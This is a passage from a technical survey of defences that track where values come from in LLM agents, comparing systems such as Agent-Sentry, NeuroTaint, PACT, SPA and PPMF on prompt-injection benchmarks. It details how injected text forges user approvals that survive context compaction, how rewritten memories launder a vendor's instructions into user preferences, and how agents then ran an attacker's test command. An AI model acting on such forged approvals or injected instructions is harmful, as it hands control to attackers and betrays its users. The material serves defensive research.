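Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of two or more as a sign of laundering. But ordinary research can have a depth of two, for example when the agent finds a link through a web search and opens it. The count can also miss laundering through an internal tool. If the agent reports only the extraction tool as the source of the billing address, the depth is zero, because the calculation stops at the first source that is not an untrusted retrieval.

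For this reason, the count is only one of 17 features that Agent-Sentry gives to a classifier built from many small decision trees. Another feature checks whether an argument appears word for word in any earlier untrusted result, regardless of what the agent reported. This would catch the exact copy of the vendor's address but not the reformatted one. If the classifier's result is uncertain, Agent-Sentry checks sensitive values against a list from earlier legitimate runs, then uses a language model as a final judge. Sequeira and colleagues also built a version that replaces the decision trees with rules.

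Knowing a value's source can help where a list of approved values cannot. In one simulated office, the same person is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen recipient in others. A fixed list must either allow her address in all of these tasks or block it in all of them. Agent-Sentry can detect that the address came from an untrusted result and have the judge check whether the user wanted to email her.

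The researchers tested the system by replaying 5,380 recorded runs from Agent-Sentry Bench, a set they had created, and 670 runs of tasks from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage of legitimate runs allowed, then the percentage of attacks blocked.

| Runs used to build the defence | Runs used to test it | Decision trees | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
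| Agent-Sentry Bench | Different runs from the same set | 96.4 / 96.8 | 89.3 / 95.3 |
| Agent-Sentry Bench | Existing benchmarks | 64.4 / 90.9 | 79.1 / 95.0 |
| Existing benchmarks | Different runs from the same benchmarks | 69.1 / 91.2 | 87.1 / 93.2 |
| Existing benchmarks | The same runs | not tested | 95.1 / 94.3 |

The paper's abstract gives the figures in the last row, but they come from runs that the defence had already seen. The second row is a better guide to how it might perform on unfamiliar tasks. Sequeira and colleagues attribute much of the lower utility in that row to tasks in which every sensitive value comes from an untrusted document. These values look like injected ones to a classifier trained mainly on requests in which the user supplied at least one sensitive value.

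These scores measure the final decisions, not how often the agent named its sources correctly. The share of attacks blocked also varied little, from 90.8% to 92.3%, across three wordings of the injection. But these were general-purpose injections, not designed to make the agent misreport its sources. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could influence the reports, and that their text checks reduce this problem without removing it.

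### Auditing a finished run

NeuroTaint, the system that Cai and colleagues built, examines an agent's log after the run. For each sensitive call, it looks for evidence that an earlier untrusted source contributed. It starts with four comparisons of the text:

1. It adds a unique marker to the text from each source and checks whether the marker appears in the call.
2. It finds the longest sequence that the source and the argument share, in the same order but possibly with gaps. A match needs at least 15% of the length of the shorter text.
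3. It converts both texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how similar they are.
4. It divides a long source into small pieces and compares each piece with the argument, because one injected sentence barely changes the embedding of a whole page.

If these checks find nothing, NeuroTaint tests for implicit influence. It replaces the source's text with something neutral, such as a message that the search returned no results, and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call. NeuroTaint doesn't rerun the agent, so both the answer and its confidence score are the model's own estimates.

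The text comparisons suit prose better than addresses. An agent can copy an address without copying the marker. If the second comparison works on single characters, it may match almost any short address to a long page, since most of the address's characters will appear somewhere on the page in the same order. Embeddings have a similar weakness, because two addresses that differ by one character can have very similar embeddings but lead to different servers.

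NeuroTaint also keeps source labels on text that an agent saves and retrieves in a later session, so it can detect delayed influence through memory.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, which they built from 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of the scenarios, untrusted data was meant to influence a sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these 200 flows and raised 16 false alarms in the other half.

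| Main evidence needed to find the flow | Scenarios | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| The marker | 15 | 15 |
| Shared text | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| A match with one part of a long source | 15 | 15 |
| The prediction about the agent's behaviour | 40 | 37 |

Seven of the 13 missed flows had been paraphrased several times. Most of the false alarms occurred when the output was on the same topic as the source, or repeated something the model could have learned in training. The categories in the table follow NeuroTaint's own methods, so the benchmark contains the kinds of flow the system was designed to find.

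The comparison with FIDES is less informative than it looks because the version tested hardly distinguished scenarios with a flow from those without one. It flagged 108 of the 200 with a flow and 106 of the 200 without. Many of the harmless scenarios also contained the kind of path between tools that FIDES flags. On two older benchmarks, which label unsafe actions instead of data flows, the two systems scored almost the same.

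When Claude Opus 4.6 ran the agent instead of GPT-4.1 mini, the share of flows that NeuroTaint found fell from 93.5% to 54.7%. The audit itself may not have become worse, because TaintBench fixes its labels before the agent runs. If a stronger model refuses the attack, the flow never happens but still counts as one that NeuroTaint missed.

The audit averaged 0.25 seconds per run and did not slow the agent down, but it cannot stop a call that the agent has already made. AgentTracer is also meant to reconstruct an attack after it has happened. Such systems are useful for finding the source of a wrong setting or a leaked document, but not for preventing an irreversible payment.

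### Which methods detect the three addresses?

The table shows whether each method would connect the address in `deploy_config` to the vendor's page, based on how the methods work rather than on an experiment.

| Method | Exact copy | Reformatted address | Backup chosen because of the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label for the whole context | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PACT's resolver | Yes, or it assigns low trust | Yes, or it assigns low trust | No |
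| RTBAS | Yes, or it hides the page | Yes, or it hides the page | Yes, or it hides the page |
| Siddiqui and colleagues' regeneration | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the model chooses differently without the page |
| Agent-Sentry | Yes | Only if the agent reports the page | Only if the agent reports the page |
| NeuroTaint | Yes, after the call | Probably, after the call | After the call, if the model's prediction is right |

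The backup address is the hardest case because its text comes from a trusted source, the inventory. PACT's resolver finds the address there and stops searching. Agent-Sentry has the agent report where it got the value, and the agent can truthfully answer "the inventory". To reveal that the page affected its choice, the agent would have to say so without being asked.

NeuroTaint can also miss the page's influence if the company has listed the inventory as an untrusted source. The text comparison would then match the address to the inventory, and NeuroTaint tests for implicit influence only if the text comparisons find nothing.

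RTBAS's protection does not depend on knowing why the agent chose the backup. If the page was visible, the call carries the page's label. If the screener left the page out, the agent never read the false claim. Labeling the whole context gives the same protection without a screener, but it blocks more legitimate calls.

### How accurate do the labels need to be?

Fan and colleagues tested the accuracy of PACT's automatic labels on 20 real tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. PACT assigned the correct role to 87.1% of arguments and the correct provenance to 77.4%. Fan and colleagues do not state how many arguments they checked. The smallest sample that fits both percentages is 31, with 27 correct roles and 24 correct provenance labels. With that sample size, the 95% confidence interval for provenance accuracy would run from about 60%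 to 89%.

PACT was also tested with deliberately wrong argument roles to see how much its performance would fall. These results were obtained with extra safeguards in place, which apply to sensitive tools whatever roles their arguments have.

| Errors in the roles | Utility | Security |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% wrong at random | 95.5% | 94.5% |
| 30% wrong at random | 86% | 88% |
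| 50% wrong at random | 72% | 88% |
| Every target treated as content | 100% | 40% |
| Every content argument treated as a target | 40% | 100% |

Random errors do limited damage because some make the rules stricter while others make them looser. Even with half the roles wrong, PACT stopped 88% of attacks, or 84% without the extra safeguards. Treating every target as content is far worse because it lets external data set recipients, addresses and paths. The opposite mistake, treating all content as targets, blocks many legitimate calls but lets no attack through.

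Real errors are unlikely to be random. PACT assigns roles partly from argument names, so an unfamiliar name for a recipient could cause the same mistake in every tool that uses it. We can therefore infer little from the 88% figure about a system whose mistakes follow a pattern. The 40% figure is closer to what an unfamiliar naming convention could cause.

Giving a source too much trust is worse still, because a wrong output specification affects everything the tool returns, while a wrong role affects only one argument of one tool. If a web-reading tool is set to return USER trust, an address from any page can pass the trust check for a target. Combining the address with other trusted values does not correct the error, because the merge rule takes the lowest recorded trust level and the address's recorded level is already too high.

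The monitor gets no warning when a trust level is too high, and the origin set helps only if the sink forbids the web-reading tool. People are also slower to notice this error, because a blocked call leads to complaints while a successful attack may look like normal work.

The error study varied only the roles, so it does not show how many attacks would succeed at PACT's 77.4% provenance accuracy. The number would depend on whether the wrong labels were mostly too low or too high. When PACT ran on AgentDojo, Fan and colleagues found that wrong roles caused false blocks and that wrong provenance mainly affected tasks that moved data from the web to an email. They identify excessive trust in tool outputs as the most important remaining failure.

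### Can an attacker mislead the model that assigns the labels?

Many of these methods use a language model to judge influence, and that model may have to read the attacker's text. Xiang and colleagues raise this objection to AgentArmor. As Sequeira and colleagues describe it, AgentArmor turns an agent's run into a graph of its data and control dependencies, then checks the graph against fixed security rules. A language model helps build the graph. If injected text causes the model to omit the link between a web page and a recipient, the call will pass even strict rules.

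The usual safeguard is to limit what a model's error can permit. PACT does not use its classifier to determine the origin of authority-bearing arguments, and RTBAS hides untrusted text that its screener classifies as unnecessary for the next step. Agent-Sentry treats any source it cannot identify as untrusted. An attacker who causes an error in PACT's classifier or RTBAS's screener gains much less than one who causes an error in the model that draws AgentArmor's graph.

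But a cautious default works only when the software flags a value's origin as uncertain. PACT's resolver doesn't flag the backup address, because the address matches the inventory exactly. Agent-Sentry can also fail to apply its default if the agent names the wrong source without marking it as uncertain and the text checks find nothing to contradict it.

Language-model judges can also be unreliable when no one is trying to deceive them. When Sequeira and colleagues used their judge alone on Agent-Sentry Bench, it allowed 98.0% of legitimate runs and blocked 95.4% of attacks. With a basic prompt instead of the tuned one, the same model allowed only 82.0% and blocked only 75.5%. They therefore use the judge for as few decisions as possible, 3.1% in the version with decision trees.

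The more often the software assigns low trust to values it cannot trace, the more legitimate calls it blocks or refers to the user. An attacker can exploit this with a web page that gets RTBAS's screener to mark it as relevant. The page can then make the system interrupt the user or abandon the task, though it cannot make a sensitive call go through unnoticed.

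## Does a value's origin survive context compaction and long-term memory?

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When an agent's conversation nearly fills the window, the software has a model summarise it, discards the older messages and lets the agent continue from the summary. This is called compaction, and any agent that works for long enough will go through it. Long-term memory is similar but carries information between tasks. A model writes short notes during one task, and the agent reads them in another.

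A single label for the whole context is easy to keep through compaction, because the summary takes the label of the context it replaces. If the context was untrusted, the summary is too. Compaction therefore doesn't count as the fresh session that Dongol's proof requires before a monitor can restore withdrawn tools.

Labels on single values are harder to keep. In the billing example, a summary might include the service's address but not whether it came from the inventory or the vendor's page. The summary is new text, so the address in it has no label unless the software derives one.

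### How some coding agents lose track of the speaker

Before compaction, an agent's software stores each message with a typed role, a separate field that marks it as coming from the user, the model or a tool. The message's text cannot change this field. When preparing a summary, some coding agents discard these fields and join the whole conversation into one string, marking each speaker with a label in ordinary text. If a file or web page contains text that imitates the user's label, the summarising model cannot distinguish it from a real user message.

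In *Compaction Laundering*, Dabirsiaghi (2026) of the security firm Pixee tested nine open-source coding agents for this flaw. In each test, something the agent had read contained a false approval worded as if the user had given it. The agent's own compaction code and prompt then produced a summary, with five runs on each of three models.

| How the agent passes on the conversation | Agent | Summaries that attributed the approval to the user |
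|---|---|---|
| One string with text labels | pi, opencode, Aider | 15 of 15 each |
| One string with text labels | OpenHands | 14 of 15 |
| One string with text labels | Cline | 13 of 15 |
| Messages with typed roles | Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Continue | 0 of 15 each |

A language model scored the summaries, and a model from another family agreed with it on all 18 that Dabirsiaghi checked. The imitation label causes most of the misattribution. In a separate test with pi's prompt, 87% of summaries attributed the approval to the user when it had the label, compared with 6% when the same words appeared without it.

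The summarising model can produce a false attribution without obeying the injected text, because it is accurately recording what the user wants from a conversation in which one speaker is misidentified. With pi, the false attribution appeared in all three runs at every length tested, up to about 908,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Over five rounds of compaction, the share of pi's summaries with the false attribution stayed at 67%, because each round summarised the previous summary, which no longer contained evidence of where the approval came from.

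### Acting on a false memory

A false approval in a summary does no harm until the agent relies on it. To measure how often that happens, Dabirsiaghi gave pi's summaries to a simple agent that could run commands in an isolated test environment. When the original conversation had about 2,400 or 26,000 tokens, the agent ran the attacker's harmless test command in five out of five runs. At about 112,000 and 263,000 tokens, it did so in two out of five. Every summary still contained the false approval, but it was less prominent in summaries of longer conversations, which probably explains the drop.

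A genuine approval from the user had the same effect as the forged one: the command ran in five of five runs at 26,000 tokens and two of five at 263,000. The agent was evidently more cautious about the command in general in the longer sessions and had not detected the forgery. The other four vulnerable agents were tested in sessions of about 300,000 tokens, where the command ran in four of five runs for OpenHands and one of five for each of the other three. The tests on these four agents forced the approval into the summary, so they measure only what happens once it is there.

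Dabirsiaghi also tested the complete pi program in paired sessions that differed by one forged line on a web page. In all six sessions with the forged line, the agent first inspected the attacker's script and refused to run it, but in three of them it ran the script after compaction. In the six sessions without the line, the agent never ran the script after compaction, though one session did not count because the agent had already run it beforehand. Three out of six against none out of five is weak evidence by itself, because chance would produce a split this favourable to the attack about one time in eight if the forged line had no effect.

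In one session, the summary kept the agent's concerns about the script but falsely added that the user had since approved it, which preserved the facts but reversed the conclusion. In another, the agent accepted the false approval but still refused to run the script. A third agent ran it even though its summary did not explicitly attribute any approval to the user. We therefore cannot infer the number of harmful actions from the number of false attributions, or the reverse.

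An agent's earlier refusal protects it well if the refusal survives compaction. In another experiment, the conversation included a detailed security review that ended in a refusal. The summaries included the forged approval in 27 of 30 runs, but the agent acted on it only once. However, the review was unusually thorough, and real agents may write less that a summary could preserve.

A false restriction can also do harm without causing any tool call. When a summary wrongly recorded that the user had placed a directory off limits, agents planned to avoid it in 92% of cases, compared with 98% when the restriction was genuine and 6% when there was none. An agent reviewing code could therefore skip a file that contains a backdoor, and a monitor that checks tool calls would have no call to check. These figures come from the agents' written plans, and some runs flattened the conversation for agents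 that normally keep roles typed.

All of the runs that executed commands used OpenAI models. Claude Opus 5 refused to summarise the malicious conversation in 10 of 18 attempts, which stopped the attack earlier. The outcome also depends on permissions enforced outside the model. By default, Codex runs commands without network access, so it would block a download regardless of what its memory contained. Pi has neither permission prompts nor a sandbox.

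### Comparing the remedies for compaction

| Remedy | Effect on false attributions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep roles typed | None in 60 runs | The model still has to respect the roles |
| Escape imitation labels | Expected to fall to about 6% with pi's prompt | Not measured directly |
| Check the summary in code | 77% caught, with 2% of legitimate content demoted | Not tested against an attacker who adapts |
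| Add a warning to the prompt | 13% to 30% prevented, depending on the model | Most false attributions remain |

Typed roles have the best measured result, with no failures in 60 runs. But the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%, and these runs used one kind of attack. Typed roles eventually reach the model as role tags, which Ye and colleagues found have little influence inside the model. They also do nothing about text that imitates a different field within a single tool result.

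Escaping means altering any text in a message that looks like a speaker label, so that only the software can write a real one. Dabirsiaghi recommends this as the smallest change for agents that flatten the conversation. The expected 6% is the rate for the same words without a label. With Gemini CLI's prompt and its protective instruction removed, that rate was 28%, so the benefit of escaping probably also depends on the prompt.

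A check in code works because the software still has the user's original messages when the summary comes back. It compares each statement attributed to the user with those messages and with the untrusted text. If the statement is closer to the untrusted text by a set margin, the software keeps it but marks it as unattributed. Requiring an exact match with the user's words marked 72% to 100% of legitimate content as unattributed, because good summaries paraphrase. The recommended setting did this to 2% of legitimate statements, while a setting that caught 82% of false attributions did it to 9%. The legitimate statements came from only four sessions. An attacker who imitated the user's phrasing could probably avoid detection.

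Dabirsiaghi tested the warning in the prompt by applying Gemini CLI's instruction to a flattened conversation. False attributions fell from 53% to 46% on an Anthropic model, from 83% to 62% on an OpenAI model and from 86% to 60% on a Zhipu model. These are relative reductions of 13%, 25% and 30%, though the paper's summary gives only the first two. The real Gemini CLI does not depend on this instruction, because it keeps roles typed.

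The software also has to assign a role to the finished summary. The vulnerable agents can insert it as a user message, which would mislead a monitor that reads the current conversation. For example, PACT's resolver would give the vendor's address USER trust because it appeared in the summary. A monitor can avoid this by keeping the original messages in its own record and giving the summary a separate role.

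Dabirsiaghi reported the flaw to all five affected projects before publishing. As of early October 2026, it was unclear whether any of them had released a fix.

### Memories that enter a later task

Long-term memory can lose a value's source even when nobody forges a speaker label. Suppose the vendor's page advises customers to always take the billing address from that page. A model that writes memories might store this as "the user takes billing addresses from the vendor's page". When the user asks for another update a month later, the agent finds what looks like the user's own habit. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* calls this memory provenance laundering. A filter may find no suspicious instruction in the stored text, because rewriting has turned the vendor's advice into an ordinary preference.

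A system can keep the advice without letting it determine where the agent sends traffic. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) separates permission to store something from its activation authority, which is permission for it to influence a later decision. For example, an agent might be allowed to use a memory from a web page to answer a question about the vendor, but not to change a setting.

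PPMF (Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall), the defence in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, enforces this separation with a rule called non-amplification. Rewriting may preserve information but may not increase its authority. For a claim q in a memory m, the rule is

auth(q, m) ≤ min {auth(oᵢ) : oᵢ ∈ supp(q)},

where supp(q) is the set of observations that support q. The claim can have no more authority than its least trusted support. PPMF uses six levels, which from lowest to highest are unknown, external, authenticated tool, user history, user-confirmed and system.

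The rule applies to individual claims because one memory often combines several sources. A note might contain the billing address from the vendor's page and the user's preference for making changes on Fridays. If the whole note took the level of its least trusted source, the preference would become external too. PPMF instead limits the address to external authority and leaves the preference at the level of user history. When PPMF cannot determine which observations support a claim, it keeps all the candidates and gives the claim the level of the least trusted one.

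Before a tool call, PPMF finds the memories that support the call's arguments. It first looks for explicit memory identifiers, then for matching accounts, files, addresses and similar targets. This prevents an unrelated memory that the user did confirm from lending its authority to the vendor's address. The authority required depends on the action:

- Reading requires external authority or higher.
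- Navigation requires at least user history.
- Purchases, credential changes and other actions with side effects require user confirmation.

Only an event recorded by the platform, such as the user pressing a confirmation button for that particular target, can raise a claim's authority. A sentence in memory to the effect that the user confirmed the claim doesn't change its authority. If an authenticated tool reads external data, its output still counts as external, which addresses the kind of laundering through a trusted tool that Singh measured.

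### Results for PPMF

The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, followed by the percentage of legitimate, user-confirmed actions that the agent completed. The memories in the first two columns came from Qwen2.5-14B, and those in the last came from Mistral-7B. In the web test, an attack counted as successful only if it changed something on a local server.

| Defence | Synthetic cases | Cases based on AgentDojo | Web test |
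|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3 / 100 | 49.0 / 4.2 | 90 / 100 |
| Content filter | 20.0 / 50 | 28.1 / 0 | 5 / 20 |
| Authority check without reliable memory provenance | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| PPMF | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |

PPMF's perfect scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because every legitimate action had a recorded confirmation and the attacks did not. With correct labels, PPMF only had to apply its rule. On the AgentDojo cases, it also raised completion from 4.2% to 100%. An authority check can only block actions, so it can't explain this improvement, which probably comes from a difference in how the memories were stored.

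In one set of tests with parts of the system removed, ordinary memories led to successful attacks 86.7% of the time. Filtering the memories for signs of their source after the model had written them did not change the rate, because the source was already gone. When the model described sources in the memory's text, but without an authority check, the rate was 96.7%, so the description evidently did not stop the agent from acting on the memory. The software needs to store provenance in separate fields that the model cannot edit, and check those fields before the agent acts.

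As with compaction, the rates of false attribution and harmful action differed. When the smaller model Qwen2.5-3B wrote the memories for the AgentDojo cases, 99.0% of them presented outside content as the user's history, an established workflow or something similar, but only 8.3% of the attacks succeeded. A low attack success rate in one test does not make the stored memories safe, because the agent can retrieve them again in a task where it is more likely to act on them.

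The results also depend heavily on correct labels. When 20% of the provenance was missing, PPMF treated the affected memories as untrusted, and no attacks succeeded, but completion of legitimate actions fell to 81.4%. When 10% of confirmations were forged, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when 10% of the risk labels were lowered, 11.2% did. So labels that granted too much authority led to a successful attack almost every time. The experiments did not measure whether users would tire of confirming actions.

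### How SPA carries labels between requests

SPA stores results with their labels attached, so the results do not have to pass through a summary. In *SPA*'s example, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, then on Tuesday asks it to pay the invoice. An attacker has changed the account number. If the agent stored the number as an ordinary note, Tuesday's planner might have no record that it came from an outside document.

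SPA divides each stored result into three parts:

- the value itself;
- a label with separate ranks for secrecy and integrity, where integrity means how far the system trusts the value;
- a description for later planners, which covers the value's format, its meaning, the reason for the step that produced it and the original request.

The planner writes the reason and the meaning before any tool runs, so neither contains text from the invoice. On Tuesday, the planner sees only the description and adds a step to retrieve the stored result. The value then returns to the plan with the label it had on Monday.

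Before the payment, SPA checks the combined label of the step s,

λₑ(s) = pc ⊔ λ(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(xₙ),

where λ(x₁), …, λ(xₙ) are the labels of the arguments and pc is the label of the control context, meaning the conditions under which the step runs. The operator combines two labels by

(c₁, i₁) ⊔ (c₂, i₂) = (c₁ ⊔ c₂, i₁ ⊓ i₂).

The result is at least as secret as either input and no more trusted than either. A tool may run only if the combined secrecy is within the tool's limit and the combined integrity meets its minimum.

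Including pc matters even when every argument is trustworthy. Suppose Tuesday's plan pays a supplier only if the stored invoice is overdue, and takes the account number from a trusted register. A check on the arguments alone would pass, but the payment also depends on the invoice, so the invoice's low integrity enters pc and the full check fails. A stored label preserves this implicit influence from one day to the next, which a record of the account number's origin would miss.

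To test this, *SPA* introduced AgentDojo-MQ, which divides AgentDojo's 97 tasks into sequences of two to five requests. All versions below used GPT-5.4 nano and planned each request before any tool ran.

| Version | Legitimate tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Planner sees stored values, no label checks | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Planner sees only descriptions, no label checks | 62.5% | 0.3% |
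| Planner sees only descriptions, with label checks | 35.3% | 0.2% |

These attacks were too weak to show whether the labels improve security. Almost none succeeded even without label checks, and the paper describes the attack as a poor test of delayed injection. With the checks on, the recorded success rate was 0.2%. Two of those successes occurred in runs where SPA had rejected the plan, so the agent could not have carried out the attack. At such a low rate, these two may be the only successes recorded with the checks on.

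Hiding stored values from the planner did little to stop later plans from retrieving them. When an earlier request had saved the necessary result, later plans retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. The figures fall to 80.1% and 73.4% if results that the earlier request failed to save count as misses.

The label checks were far more disruptive and stopped about 45% of runs. Like a flat monitor, SPA sets a single minimum integrity for each tool, so one untrusted argument blocks the whole call. *SPA* suggests separate requirements for each argument and limited endorsement as future improvements. PACT's argument roles would be one way to set these requirements without changing how SPA stores its labels.

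### What a stored record has to keep

A record needs at least four pieces of information in addition to its content.

| Field | What it records | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The page, file, tool or message that supplied the content | The vendor's address looks as if it came from the inventory |
| Speaker role | Whether the user, the model or a tool produced the text | Text in a file becomes the user's approval |
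| Verification status | Which check the content passed or failed, and for what purpose | A refusal becomes an approval, or one confirmation authorises a different action |
| Derivation | The earlier records and steps that produced this one | Nobody can trace a summary back to the original page |

Source and speaker role can differ. If the model writes a note about the vendor's page, the speaker is the model but the source is still the page. Recording only the speaker would make the note look like the model's own conclusion.

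Verification status should include failed and unfinished checks. For example, if an address needs the user's confirmation before compaction, it should still need it afterwards. Dabirsiaghi cites separate work by Shiyang Chen in which safety constraints disappear when a model summarises a conversation. Such losses would be hard to notice if the record kept only successful checks.

An agent can keep authority-bearing values out of the summary. The software could store the billing address with its label and put only an identifier in the summary, much as FIDES does with hidden variables. The model could then reword the summary without changing the address or its history. But this works only for values that the software identifies as important before compaction, and it does not protect a general claim such as "the user has approved the update".

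Derivation matters most when a source turns out to be wrong. Deleting the vendor's page from memory does not delete a preference that a model inferred from it, or a later summary that repeats the preference. Software needs links between these records to find them all, and an audit across sessions, such as NeuroTaint's, can help only if the agent kept those links. Chen and colleagues' survey of 683 papers found little evidence about repairing derived records. They point out that an attack needs only one path to succeed, while a repair has to cover every place where the bad information could become active again.

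## How well does provenance tracking perform in tests of whole agents?

Many of the results so far come from controlled tests, in which researchers gave a monitor the correct labels and had it judge individual calls. In a test of a whole agent, the model chooses the calls, the software infers the labels, and the agent has to finish the user's task. These tests are closer to real use, but a low score is harder to explain because it could come from the model, the labels or the rules.

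### How AgentDojo scores an agent

AgentDojo is the most widely used benchmark of this kind. It simulates a bank, a Slack workspace, a travel service, and an office with email, calendars and files. Its 97 user tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill. To test an attack, AgentDojo pairs a user task with an injection task, which is something the attacker wants done, and hides an instruction to do the injection task in data the agent will read.

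Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, describe three scores for such tests:

- benign utility, the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack;
- utility under attack, the share it completes when there is one;
- attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

Security is 100% minus the attack success rate.

### PACT's results on AgentDojo

Fan and colleagues ran PACT on all 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Their software wrote 74 tool contracts automatically and inferred the provenance of each argument during the run. Each cell in the table shows benign utility first and security second, both as percentages.

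| Model | No defence | FIDES | CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6 / 92.6 | 19.6 / 88.9 | 11.3 / 100 | 18.6 / 100 |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8 / 88.9 | 59.8 / 85.2 | 29.9 / 100 | 45.4 / 100 |
| Qwen-max | 46.4 / 96.3 | 50.5 / 96.3 | 29.9 / 100 | 38.1 / 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4 / 96.3 | 48.5 / 96.3 | 28.9 / 100 | 42.3 / 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8 / 88.9 | 55.7 / 88.9 | 30.9 / 100 | 46.4 / 100 |

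Fan and colleagues emphasise the last three rows, which they call the strongest models. There, PACT completed 8 to 16 percentage points more of the tasks than CaMeL, with the same perfect security. (Without a defence, Qwen-plus completed more tasks than any of the three.)

The gain in security over an undefended agent is much less certain. Every security figure in the table is a multiple of 1/27, so one injection task accounts for 3.7 percentage points. With no defence, 26 of the 27 attacks failed on each of Qwen-max and Qwen2.5-72B, and 24 failed on GPT-4o-mini. PACT therefore stopped one more attack on each Qwen model and three more on GPT-4o-mini. Even for GPT-4o-mini, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, at roughly 72% to 96% without a defence and 88% to 100% with PACT.

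Compared with the undefended agent, FIDES completed four more user tasks on Qwen-max and stopped one fewer attack on Qwen-plus. A security check is unlikely to cause either change, so differences of a few tasks may just be variation between runs.

The paper also reports inconsistent results. Its text gives PACT 96.3% security on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus, and a later table gives the same figure for what appears to be Qwen-turbo, but the main table gives 100% for both. The difference is one injection task. It does not affect the three models that Fan and colleagues emphasise, but the paper does not consistently support the claim that every attack failed on all five models.

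The drop in utility with PACT is easier to see. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 58 tasks without a defence and 45 with PACT, and with Qwen-plus the number fell from 59 to 44. Across the three emphasised models, PACT stopped five more attacks and completed 25 fewer user tasks. This trade could still be worthwhile, because one fraudulent payment can do more harm than several unfinished errands, but a company would need to know how often its agents face attacks to decide.

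Fan and colleagues also used AgentDojo to test whether argument roles matter. When every argument required at least USER trust, the agent completed 14 tasks and every attack failed. When every argument accepted EXTERNAL data, it completed 18 tasks and 25 attacks failed. When the required trust depended on each argument's role, it completed 18 tasks and 26 attacks failed. This agrees with the 17-scenario comparison, where the labels were correct, but roles added only four completed tasks over the first setting and one failed attack over the second.

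### Newer models and stronger attacks

The models in these tests are far behind those of late 2026. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a later version of AgentDojo, with 949 combinations of user and injection tasks and a simple defence that repeated the user's request during the run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 each completed 93.8% of the tasks, and none of the benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded on either. Against attacks like these, PACT could not make either model more secure and could only reduce its utility.

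However, fixed attacks are a weak test. Xiang and colleagues object that existing benchmarks use prewritten attacks instead of an attacker who adapts to the defence. When Chen and colleagues let an attacking program revise its text up to 800 times per case, it succeeded against GPT-5.5 in 11.3% of 80 AgentDojo cases and against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 90%.

PACT should in principle resist repeated attempts better, because its checks do not depend on an injection's wording. In controlled tests with correct labels, Fan and colleagues tried 25 attacks designed with knowledge of the monitor, and all failed. But an adaptive attacker facing the deployed system would look for values that the system labels wrongly, and the AgentDojo results do not show how often such an attacker would succeed.

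### Why CaMeL scored so low

In Fan and colleagues' runs, CaMeL completed 11% to 31% of the tasks, between half and two-thirds of what the same models completed without a defence. By contrast, Li and colleagues report that in CaMeL's published AgentDojo results, almost no attacks succeeded and utility remained high.

The gap is probably because Fan and colleagues tested a simplified CaMeL that judges whole calls, as they did in their 17-scenario comparison. They also report a CaMeL score on Agent-SafetyBench, a broader safety benchmark, but *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of its tests on that benchmark because CaMeL's interpreter and policies would not fit without "replacing the core defense".

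Stricter or incomplete policies would also lower CaMeL's utility. *AutoDojo* (2026), another study of defences, reports that CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tasks. The choice of model could contribute too, because CaMeL's planner has to write a correct program before it sees any data, which is harder for a weak model than choosing one call at a time. The papers do not separate these causes, and PACT's lead of 8 to 16 points was measured against only one version of CaMeL, with older models.

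### Few AgentDojo tasks require replanning

Li and colleagues report that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need dynamic planning, and Xiang and colleagues cite the same figure. An agent that never revised its plan could therefore, in principle, complete the other 91 tasks (94%). In the bill-payment task, for instance, the agent can tell from the request alone that it has to read a file and then send money.

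A defence that lets an agent replan safely can therefore gain at most about six points here. The tasks are also short, averaging 3.5 steps, and the data rarely contain instructions that the agent should follow. A defence can ignore every instruction in a web page or email and lose almost no points, whereas on a real website the agent might have to follow an instruction to log in before paying. PACT's AgentDojo scores show how it handles mixed sources in short tasks, but they are very weak evidence about tracking values through repeated replanning.

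### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to fill this gap. It has 60 user tasks covering shopping, managing code on GitHub and daily life. In every task, the agent has to change its plan in response to what it finds and read at least one helpful instruction from a third party. Tasks average 7.1 steps, 33 available tools and about three applications.

In one shopping task, the user asks the agent to check the rating of shoes bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, to buy a different pair for no more than $100. The agent has to find the order, look up the rating, search for another pair and compare prices before it can select what to buy.

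Combining the user tasks with 28 injection tasks gives 560 attack cases. Li and colleagues put injections only where an outsider could plausibly place text, such as a web page's advertising banner. They also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, because agents often stopped to ask and left the task unfinished. This instruction removes a step that several provenance defences use when they cannot tell whether a value is acceptable.

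Each cell below gives benign utility, then security, as percentages. CaMeL is the only system in the table that tracks where individual values come from. Progent and DRIFT adjust rules or plans during a run.

| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3 / 62.2 | 0 / 100 | 6.7 / 98.3 | 30.0 / 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7 / 79.4 | 0 / 100 | 25.0 / 98.4 | 36.7 / 98.9 |
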